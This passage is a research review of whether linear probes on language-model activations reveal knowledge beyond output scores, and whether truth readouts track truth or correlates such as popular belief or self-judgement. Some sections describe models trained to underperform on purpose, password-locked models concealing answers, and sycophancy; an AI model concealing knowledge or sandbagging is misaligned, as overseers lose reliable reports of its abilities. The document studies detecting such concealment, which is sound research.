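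Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared these levels in models that accept pictures as well as text. They asked the models whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. A linear probe could predict nearly everything about the scene from the activations. When it used only the scores for "yes" and "no", it could mainly predict things that affect the answer, such as how noisy the picture was. With the scores of more words, it could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the models hadn't been asked about. A probe that is more accurate than a model's answers may therefore have found only information that is also in the scores.

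### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that models know more than they say in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, then sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model showed no preference for the right answer. On trivia questions, the probe detected a Mistral model's errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method that used only the output. The difference was smaller for a Llama model, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the best output-only method.

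Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, then gave hidden knowledge a precise definition. They measure knowledge by how often a scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. For a question q, they form every pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. If S(q, a) is the score of answer a, then

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs)

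K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. K is similar to AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a method can't do well just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

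Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores, since nobody can try every possible one. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. For the third, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a linear probe.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

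| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

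Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model was most likely to write "BMW", and it rated the wrong answer "BMW Group" exactly as likely to be correct as the right answer "Volvo Buses". The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight pairs, though "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

The full study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to grade them. If the correct answer wasn't among them, they added it from their database. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with a right answer the model had given and a wrong one sampled from it.

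The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, so if the output score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was much better at judging answers than at writing them. Since the models are similar in size, the amount of hidden knowledge probably depends a lot on how developers built and trained each model.

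On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the output scores used none. The researchers kept the test facts out of the training questions, so the probe can't have learned the facts themselves, but the marked answers did help it find which internal features track correctness. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same answers to judge correctness. The answers that the researchers added also name real people and companies, while some of the sampled wrong answers may be invented names,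 so responding to familiar names would raise the probe's score somewhat.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. For example, swapping "application" and "module" turned "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" into a false conclusion.

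The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on kinds of argument absent from the probe's training data. Taken alone, these two results would suggest that the model could judge validity much better than its answers showed.

Villuri and colleagues also looked at the margin, which is the output score for YES minus the score for NO. With no training, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to have a higher margin, but the margin was above zero for every conclusion, so the model answered YES to all of them.

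Suppose the margins are 4.1 and 3.4 for two valid conclusions, and 2.6 and 1.8 for two invalid ones. If only the two words are considered, these margins give YES a probability between 86% and 98%, so the model answers YES every time. Requiring a margin above 2.93 for YES would make all four answers right. The researchers found about that threshold when they fitted a single number to most of the argument types, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% when tested on the rest. Setting the threshold at the middle of the margins, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

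Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero but left the order of the conclusions much the same. When the model could reason at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 89.8%.

In larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared.

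| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Probe's advantage (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The largest model wrote worse answers than the middle-sized one because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2% accuracy, so its worse answers were not due to a lack of knowledge either.

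Human feedback doesn't seem to have caused the bias towards YES. The 0.6B model already had it before any post-training, though the pretrained 4B model didn't. The example therefore shows that a model's answers can differ from what it knows even without raters' mistakes.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

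| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks items well | Ranks items well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Close to guessing | Ranks items well | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Neither |

The 0.6B model's logic answers mainly show miscalibration, with a little concealment. To look for the other cases, the researchers described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was wrong. The 0.6B model again said YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the knowledge was essentially absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

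That gap of about 0.12 is the largest in the study, and it appears on a task the model can only partly do. Concealment may therefore be most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Developers would most want help with those tasks, but the probe is also fairly inaccurate on them.

A threshold can't fix every bad output. With arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A few correct labels would be enough to detect this, and reversing the scores would fix it.

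Part of the probe's success on the logic task also came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe given only the conclusions, without the premises, still scored 0.817. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of two things, its score fell to 0.592, while the probe given the premises scored 0.915. The model did check some of the logic, but less than a reader would infer from the headline figure.

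Many studies have models write free-form answers instead of choosing between YES and NO. In that setting, Villuri and colleagues found that visible features of the text could identify correct answers as well as or better than activations. A classifier that used ten such features, including length, format and completeness, identified the 4B model's correct conclusions with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. This was because the models often failed by writing fragments, which made many errors easy to see.

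The same experiment shows how bad labels can make a probe look more accurate than it is. The researchers first marked answers as correct if they contained the right keywords. When they replaced these marks with careful judgements by two strong language models, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the keyword marks, a probe seemed to predict correctness well even on new kinds of argument, but it was partly predicting marking errors. Testing on new kinds of argument didn't expose this because the keyword marks were wrong in the same way there.

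### What a threshold can't explain

A badly chosen threshold for the output scores can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. K depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and moving the threshold is equivalent to adding the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the probe's advantage on logic had almost disappeared at 4 billion parameters, while the fact questions showed large gaps at 7 to 9 billion. The type of task may matter more, since a logic puzzle's prompt contains everything the model needs, but a question about an obscure author's spouse requires it to find one association among millions.

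In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues studied this kind of recall in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the original passage up to the missing part. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two asking for the club and two asking for the band.

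The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. The main difficulty was recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. It recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

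Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. Their study didn't use activations, so it can't test this directly, but it does suggest comparing a probe with a model that has had time to reason. Gekhman and colleagues took their output scores from a single pass with no reasoning, so a better prompt might close some of the 40% gap they found.

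Larger models can also be better at judging their own answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, so the researchers could check which facts each model had seen. On material from its training text, the 7B model judged its own answers correctly only 28–34% of the time. It would have scored about the same by calling nearly all of them wrong, as a badly placed threshold would make it do. A linear probe scored 80–83% on the same material. In the 32B model, self-judgement scored 80–84% and the probe 71–78%.

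Neither method worked on questions about events after the models' release, which the researchers had filtered to remove any the models could answer. On these questions, the 32B model's self-judgement scored 53–55% and the probe about 51%. This is the absent case, and the probe reassuringly didn't find knowledge the model could not have had.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly just by recognising hard questions, which it could do using any capable model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also have privileged knowledge, meaning information about their own correctness that other models' activations don't contain. They trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on the activations of different models that had read the same question. All the probes had to predict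 whether the first model would answer correctly.

Over full test sets, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activations did. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so one model's activations could predict another's success. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations were slightly better at predicting its success on factual questions, but still had no advantage in maths.

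The advantage on factual questions is small. When the comparison included a 32B model, it was at most 0.034 AUROC, averaged across layers. The reported figures imply that this largest gain was from about 0.50 to 0.53, so even the model's own activations barely beat guessing. The test also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because a probe trained on them will tend to use signs that the other model is about to succeed, which are always misleading on these questions. But the same handicap applied in maths, where the model's own activations had no advantage, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

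These probes read only the question, so they can't be used to tell which of two answers is better. A reward has to rank answers, and K measures that ability more directly. The finding still matters for a developer who has only labels of right and wrong answers to many different questions. A probe fitted to those labels can score well by learning which questions are hard and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

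### Recognising an answer

In a concealed information test, police examiners show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger physical response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to multiple-choice questions. The method records a model's activations at the last word of each option. For each question the model is known to answer correctly, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the right one. It then averages these differences over many questions to get a direction. On a new question, the method treats the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

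Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly and then applied the test. It picked out the right answer 70–87% of the time when the model knew it and 28–40% of the time when the model didn't (chance is 25%). It also worked on models trained to underperform on purpose. After a procedure meant to erase dangerous knowledge from one model, the test's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% on questions the model had never been able to answer.

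The direction seems to have some effect on the model's answers. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The method needed only ten questions with known answers to reach 82% on one model. A second version finds candidate directions without labels, although Dingeto still used labels to choose among them. For each question, it subtracts the average activation across the answer options from each option's activation, then looks for the directions in which the results vary most. On a set of exam questions, this version scored 81.2%, compared with 82.5% for the labelled one.

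The main limitation for rewards is that the model would have given every concealed answer in these tests if prompted to be honest. The method shows that a model still represents an answer while writing a different one, but not that it represents answers it could never give. If the model held a misconception, the method would pick out the misconception, because it finds the option the model treats as correct.

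Output scores were often useful even when models concealed answers. On one model that needed a password before it would answer properly, activations distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for output scores and 0.93 for the two combined. On another altered model, activations and output scores performed about equally well. Activations had a clearer advantage when a model gave wrong answers confidently.

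### When output probabilities are enough

A reward has to rank answers to the same prompt, which doesn't require a threshold. In the idealised account by Shapira and colleagues, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, because it multiplies them all by a factor that cancels out when they are scaled to add up to one. A model that always says YES could therefore still be a useful judge without any correction, if the developer used its margin for YES over NO as the reward.

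The developer would also have to keep the wording of the question fixed. In the tests by Villuri and colleagues, a threshold fitted to one wording gave only 63–75% accuracy on wordings that shifted the margins a lot. If the question's wording varied from answer to answer, those shifts would change the reward.

The choice of output probability also matters. Rewarding an answer because the model is likely to write it is circular. In the same account, if the reward is the logarithm of that probability and the strength of the optimisation, β, is 1, training squares every starting probability before rescaling. In the Volvo example, BMW goes from about 63 times as likely as Volvo to about 4,000 times as likely. Asking the model to judge the answer works much better, and was the best output score in every comparison by Gekhman and colleagues.

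Some hidden knowledge won't help ordinary reinforcement learning, however the developer scores answers, because training can't reward an answer the model never writes. The models Gekhman and colleagues tested answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they wrote the most likely word at each step. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability from 1,000 samples gave 22.3%, and choosing with the probe gave 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on finding better candidates, for instance from a stronger model, a search engine or a person. This is less of a problem when raters compare two answers that someone has already written.

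Output probabilities are probably enough when a model's judgements rank a set of trusted items about as well as a probe does, as they did on logic in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. If they rank the items worse, the developer can try giving the model worked examples or letting it reason first, though reasoning takes more compute than reading a probe. A probe is worth considering if a clear gap remains on the kind of task that the reward will cover. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task rarely beat output scores on a different kind of task, so an advantage on trivia is weak evidence of an advantage on medical advice. Even a probe that ranks the items better may be detecting the model's judgement of its own answer rather than the truth.

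None of these experiments included misled raters. The researchers usually trained their probes on correct labels or on answers they knew to be right, and most of the facts were too obscure for people to hold common misconceptions about them. The results show that activations sometimes rank answers better than output scores do, but they don't show whether this holds for the items raters get wrong. The models were also small. Most of the probes were used on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none on a model with more than 32 billion. The study that included the strongest models used only their answers, not their activations.

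Training on misleading labels could make the gap larger than in any of these tests, because it changes a model's output directly. Mallen and colleagues saw something like this in their quirky models, whose middle layers kept a usable record of the truth after fine-tuning had taught the models to give false answers. But a developer in that position may not need a probe, because a copy of the model saved before the training still has output scores that the raters' labels haven't affected.

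## Does a truth readout measure truth or something that usually goes with it?

A readout can do well on a truth test without measuring truth. True statements are more likely than false ones to have familiar wording, agree with what experts say and match the model's own judgement. A probe that detects any of these properties would do well on ordinary questions. But it could fail on the items that raters get systematically wrong, because popular mistakes are often familiar and widely endorsed.

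### A test that any feature can pass

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) expecting that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking an irrelevant property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose h is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to one, so the consistency term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h, so it answers yes to exactly the questions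 with an even number of letters.

Another theorem extends the result to probes with less extreme outputs. Anyone could take a probe that tracks the truth, swap its two outputs on any set of questions, and get a probe with the same loss that gives the opposite answer on exactly those questions. (Farquhar and colleagues replace each output p with 1 − p instead, after a small correction to the loss, which has the same effect.)

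There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and all of them are compatible with zero loss. Burns hoped to need only a few extra bits of information to choose the right feature from a short list, but with the loss alone, identifying the right set of answers would still take 1,000 bits.

These proofs don't show that CCS will find an irrelevant feature in practice. A linear probe can only use what the activations encode along some direction, and a model probably doesn't encode whether a question has an even number of letters. But the loss doesn't favor truth over the other features a linear probe can read, so the result depends on which feature is most prominent.

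### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having the methods sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

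In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers chose at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment badly. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained the right answer.

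This doesn't prove that the unsupervised probes found a representation of Alice's belief. The researchers point out that a probe would get the same score by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Another of their experiments looks more like a systematic rater error. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the test question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. A developer who tested such a probe only on films and animals would have missed the error. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answers about companies, and all the methods did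 on a model trained to follow instructions.

The wording of the prompt affected the probes' accuracy even when the prompt contained no opinion. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt said to take each question literally and not to fall for common myths. If a probe reads what the model knows, an instruction like this shouldn't change its accuracy. The effect was less systematic on the other two models.

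Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there are only a few truth-like features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent under negation as the truth. They didn't try to count such features.

### Features more prominent than truth

Random words and obliging characters are artificial, and CCS is only one method. Canavan and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some methods read activations, and others used the probabilities a model gives to "true" and "false". One probe had learned from correct labels, but only on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. They tested three difficulties that a developer would probably meet in practice:

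- Some other feature of the data may be more prominent than truth.
- The training items may be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.
- Some questions may have no answer that the model could know.

For the first difficulty, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and asked whether the first was better. When they added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions changed most results by less than five points, and changing its tense changed most by less than two. The researchers explain the difference by saying that another person's opinion is more prominent in the activations than punctuation or grammar.

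This is a problem for using a readout to counter sycophancy. When a rater rewards a model for agreeing with the user, the user's opinion is usually in the prompt, and a readout of the same prompt may be biased toward that opinion too.

In their test with politicians' statements, most methods tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. They found a similar problem with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity labels about as well as explicitness labels, or better. In both tests, the methods worked fine when the prompt asked about the more prominent feature, political leaning or toxicity.

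The comparison may exaggerate the problem a little for political statements. Recognising a left-wing claim is much easier than checking whether it is accurate, and an 8-billion-parameter model will lack the information to check many of these claims. This explanation applies less well to explicitness, because everything the model needs is in the comment.

### Training sets without contrast, and questions without answers

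If the proposed answers in the training set are all correct or all wrong, the subtraction of averages in CCS should remove the truth along with the "Yes" or "No" ending. On maths solutions, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and a simpler unsupervised probe did much worse than with a balanced set when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all of them were incorrect. They had no explanation for the second result. A developer is more likely to face the harmful case, since a capable model answers most questions correctly.

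For questions without answers, they mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as one that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured this by

½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. The result approaches 100% if the political scores all sit close to the average maths score, and is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

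Every method scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two sets have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the political scores had more than two-thirds the variance of the maths scores, so they indicated nearly as much confidence about topics such as gun rights as about arithmetic.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about these experiments, reports that some probes had learned to tell maths from politics. One prompting method, which repeatedly fed a model's own answers back to it as examples, ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Used as a reward, its scores would have trained a model to favour liberal answers while appearing to train it to be accurate.

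### What combining methods repaired

A possible remedy is to combine methods so that each might exclude the other's mistakes. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons. They also built ensembles, weighting the probes either by their agreement with one another or by their accuracy on the number comparisons.

None of the combinations was reliable. The ensembles that did not track political leaning in the politicians' statements still failed to separate toxicity from explicitness. The only method that worked on the online comments was the prompting method that also marked liberal answers as correct. No combination fixed the overconfidence about political claims.

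This may be because weighting probes by agreement helps only if most of them don't respond to the same irrelevant feature. Labels on number comparisons can lower the weight of a probe that gets the comparisons wrong, but not of one that responds to both truth and politics, because the comparisons have no political content.

### Familiar wording and familiar associations

Truth also correlates with familiarity. Text about a fact usually repeats the correct version in a few common forms, so a model might separate true statements from false ones partly by how closely they resemble its training text.

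Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of statements while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements to rule out failures caused by an old probe not fitting the new format. A failure would then mean that the model no longer clearly separated true from false.

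With Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The AUROC fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, measured by how badly the model predicted it. The same decline occurred across ten models, and on questions the model answered correctly in their usual form. For one kind of probe, the decline was steepest in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

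Some of the decline may occur because a sentence with enough typos is hard for anyone to understand and machine translation makes mistakes. The experiment also shows only that truth becomes harder to read in unfamiliar text, not that a familiar falsehood looks true to the readout.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, come closer to testing that. They asked models to complete more than 12,000 facts and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real association, because Obama lived and worked there.

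The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model from using the person's name when it produced the answer and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC of the best type of probe and of the answer's output probability.

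| Model and kind of error | Probe | Output probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, guess | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama, associated error | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Mistral, guess | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, associated error | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. This fits their figures well, but perhaps not completely, because the probes did somewhat better than guessing on associated errors, where output probabilities were useless. The activations therefore held a little more information about truth than the output did.

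Many human misconceptions, such as the one about Philadelphia, have the same form as the Chicago error. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, about which raters are more likely to have firm opinions. These errors made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

### Truth probes that transfer

A probe that detected only familiar associations would fail badly on negated statements. It would rank the false statement "Paris is not the capital of France" above the true statement "Paris is not the capital of Japan", because Paris and France are the more familiar pair.

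Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. A probe can beat chance without being very accurate, but one that detected familiar pairs instead of truth would have scored below chance, because negating a statement reverses its truth without changing the pair.

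Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures on negation in earlier studies came from weak models rather than weak probes. Haller and colleagues found that negation did no harm when they trained a new probe on the negated statements. A probe can therefore read the truth of a negated statement even in mid-sized models, but the direction that works for plain statements may not work for negated ones.

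The probes trained on plain statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to question answering. A control experiment showed that the probes' accuracy depended on what the model had learned. On the animal topic, the probes scored a perfect AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

Other researchers have found that truth probes fail to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles the two sets of results by arguing that some directions in a model mark truth across many subjects and others in only one. The general directions helped detect falsehoods, but the specific ones had more influence on what the model wrote.

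The same paper reports that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies further from those of other kinds of falsehood. A general truth probe may therefore be weakest on a type of error that human feedback encourages.

### Right answers that the model rejects

A readout that transfers widely must measure some general property of answers, but that property could be whether the model would endorse an answer rather than whether the answer is true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by looking at answers that were either true or endorsed by the model, but not both.

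Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths problems and questions about which actor played a film role. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer from the same model, then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both judgements, which gives four groups.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
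|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

A model that says 14 × 14 is 197 and then confirms it has given an answer in group C. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before asking for the judgement. If each letter also stands for its group's average activations, three directions are

Mixed = A − D

Self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

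The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers with correctness held fixed. The correctness direction is the difference between correct and wrong answers with endorsement held fixed. Adding the two gives the mixed direction, A − D. Models usually endorse correct answers (group A) and reject wrong ones (group D), so an ordinary probe learns mostly from these two groups, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on correctness or self-judgement.

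Groups B (correct answers that the model rejected) and C (wrong answers that it endorsed) can distinguish a readout of correctness from a readout of the model's own judgement. A readout of correctness should score B above C, and a readout of self-judgement should score C above B. Lu fitted a direction to correct and wrong answers in one subject, either maths or films, without using any self-judgements, then applied it to the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction scored C above B.

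The separate directions showed the same pattern. The table gives each direction's AUROC for predicting its own property on groups B and C, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Test | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the same subject | 0.65–0.92 | 0.22–0.48 in seven of eight tests, above 0.5 in one |
| From maths to films or the reverse | 0.57–0.93 | 0.17–0.44 |
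| From either subject to exam questions and TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.82 | 0.21–0.49 |

The correctness direction usually did worse than guessing, so it also tracked the model's judgement. Adjusting for answer length and the model's probability of writing the answer didn't remove the difference in the tests between maths and films.

These figures understate the influence of correctness. The model's judgement is always wrong in groups B and C, so even a small influence from self-judgement makes a direction look much worse at tracking correctness. Lu therefore also estimated the two influences separately, using all four groups. Self-judgement still had more influence than correctness on both scores in all eight transfers between maths and films.

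The sample is also unusual because it includes only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and judges confidently both times. On these maths problems, the smaller Qwen model's judgements were right just 59% of the time, by Lu's counts. The directions are simple differences between averages, so a trained probe might separate correct answers from incorrect ones better. Gekhman and colleagues' trained probes ranked answers more accurately than the model did when asked, which they couldn't have done by reading its self-judgement alone.

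A readout of self-judgement could still be a useful reward where the model knows better than the raters, but the developer could probably get much the same signal by asking the model.

### When the rival feature is what people believe

When a truth readout is used as a reward, the most important thing it might measure instead of truth is popular belief, because raters' labels record what raters believe. Researchers can adapt Lu's four groups to this case by sorting statements by whether they are true and whether people think they are true. If a developer trains a readout only on items that raters get right, all the true items are believed and all the false ones disbelieved, so the readout combines truth and belief in the same way that Lu's mixed direction combines correctness and self-judgement.

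In an example, one activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is 1.2 for believed statements and −1.2 for disbelieved ones. The averages of the two training groups differ by 2 on the truth activation and by 2.4 on the belief activation. Using these differences as weights gives the following scores.

| Statement | Truth activation | Belief activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
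| True and believed | 1 | 1.2 | 4.88 |
| False but believed | −1 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| True but disbelieved | 1 | −1.2 | −0.88 |
| False and disbelieved | −1 | −1.2 | −4.88 |

This readout is right on every item that people judge correctly and wrong on every misconception. If the truth activation were 1.2 and the belief activation 1, it would be right on the misconceptions too. A small change in the relative strength of the two activations therefore determines whether the readout follows truth or belief, and no test on items that people judge correctly could show which one it follows.

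Wrong labels make this problem worse. Suppose the developer uses raters' labels on all items, and raters are wrong on a share e of them, with the errors spread evenly over true and false statements. The average difference in the truth activation is then multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the difference in the belief activation stays the same. For the readout to get misconceptions right, truth has to be more prominent than belief by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2e). That is about 5% more if raters are wrong on 5% of items, and 29% more if they are wrong on 20%. A probe that adjusts its weights to fit the labels would do worse than this average, because the belief activation alone fits them perfectly.

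Most checks that show whether a readout tracks something other than truth don't work for popular belief. Experimenters can randomly attach the word "Banana" or a professor's opinion to statements, but they can't randomly assign what the public believes. Checking for consistency under negation doesn't help either, because people who believe a statement mostly reject its negation. The remaining option is to test the readout on common misconceptions whose correct answers are known.

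Labelled misconceptions would also let a developer compute a separate truth direction, as Lu did for correctness. Lu's results suggest that such a direction may not work even on new questions about the same subject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a more encouraging result for historical falsehoods, where the direction for what people once believed was almost unrelated to the one for truth.

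It is hard to say how prominent popular belief usually is. In the tests with Alice and the professor, the prompt included the opinion, which probably made it stand out. A plain factual question doesn't mention what most people think. But telling Chinchilla to avoid common myths improved its probes on misconceptions, so popular answers may have some influence even when nobody states them.

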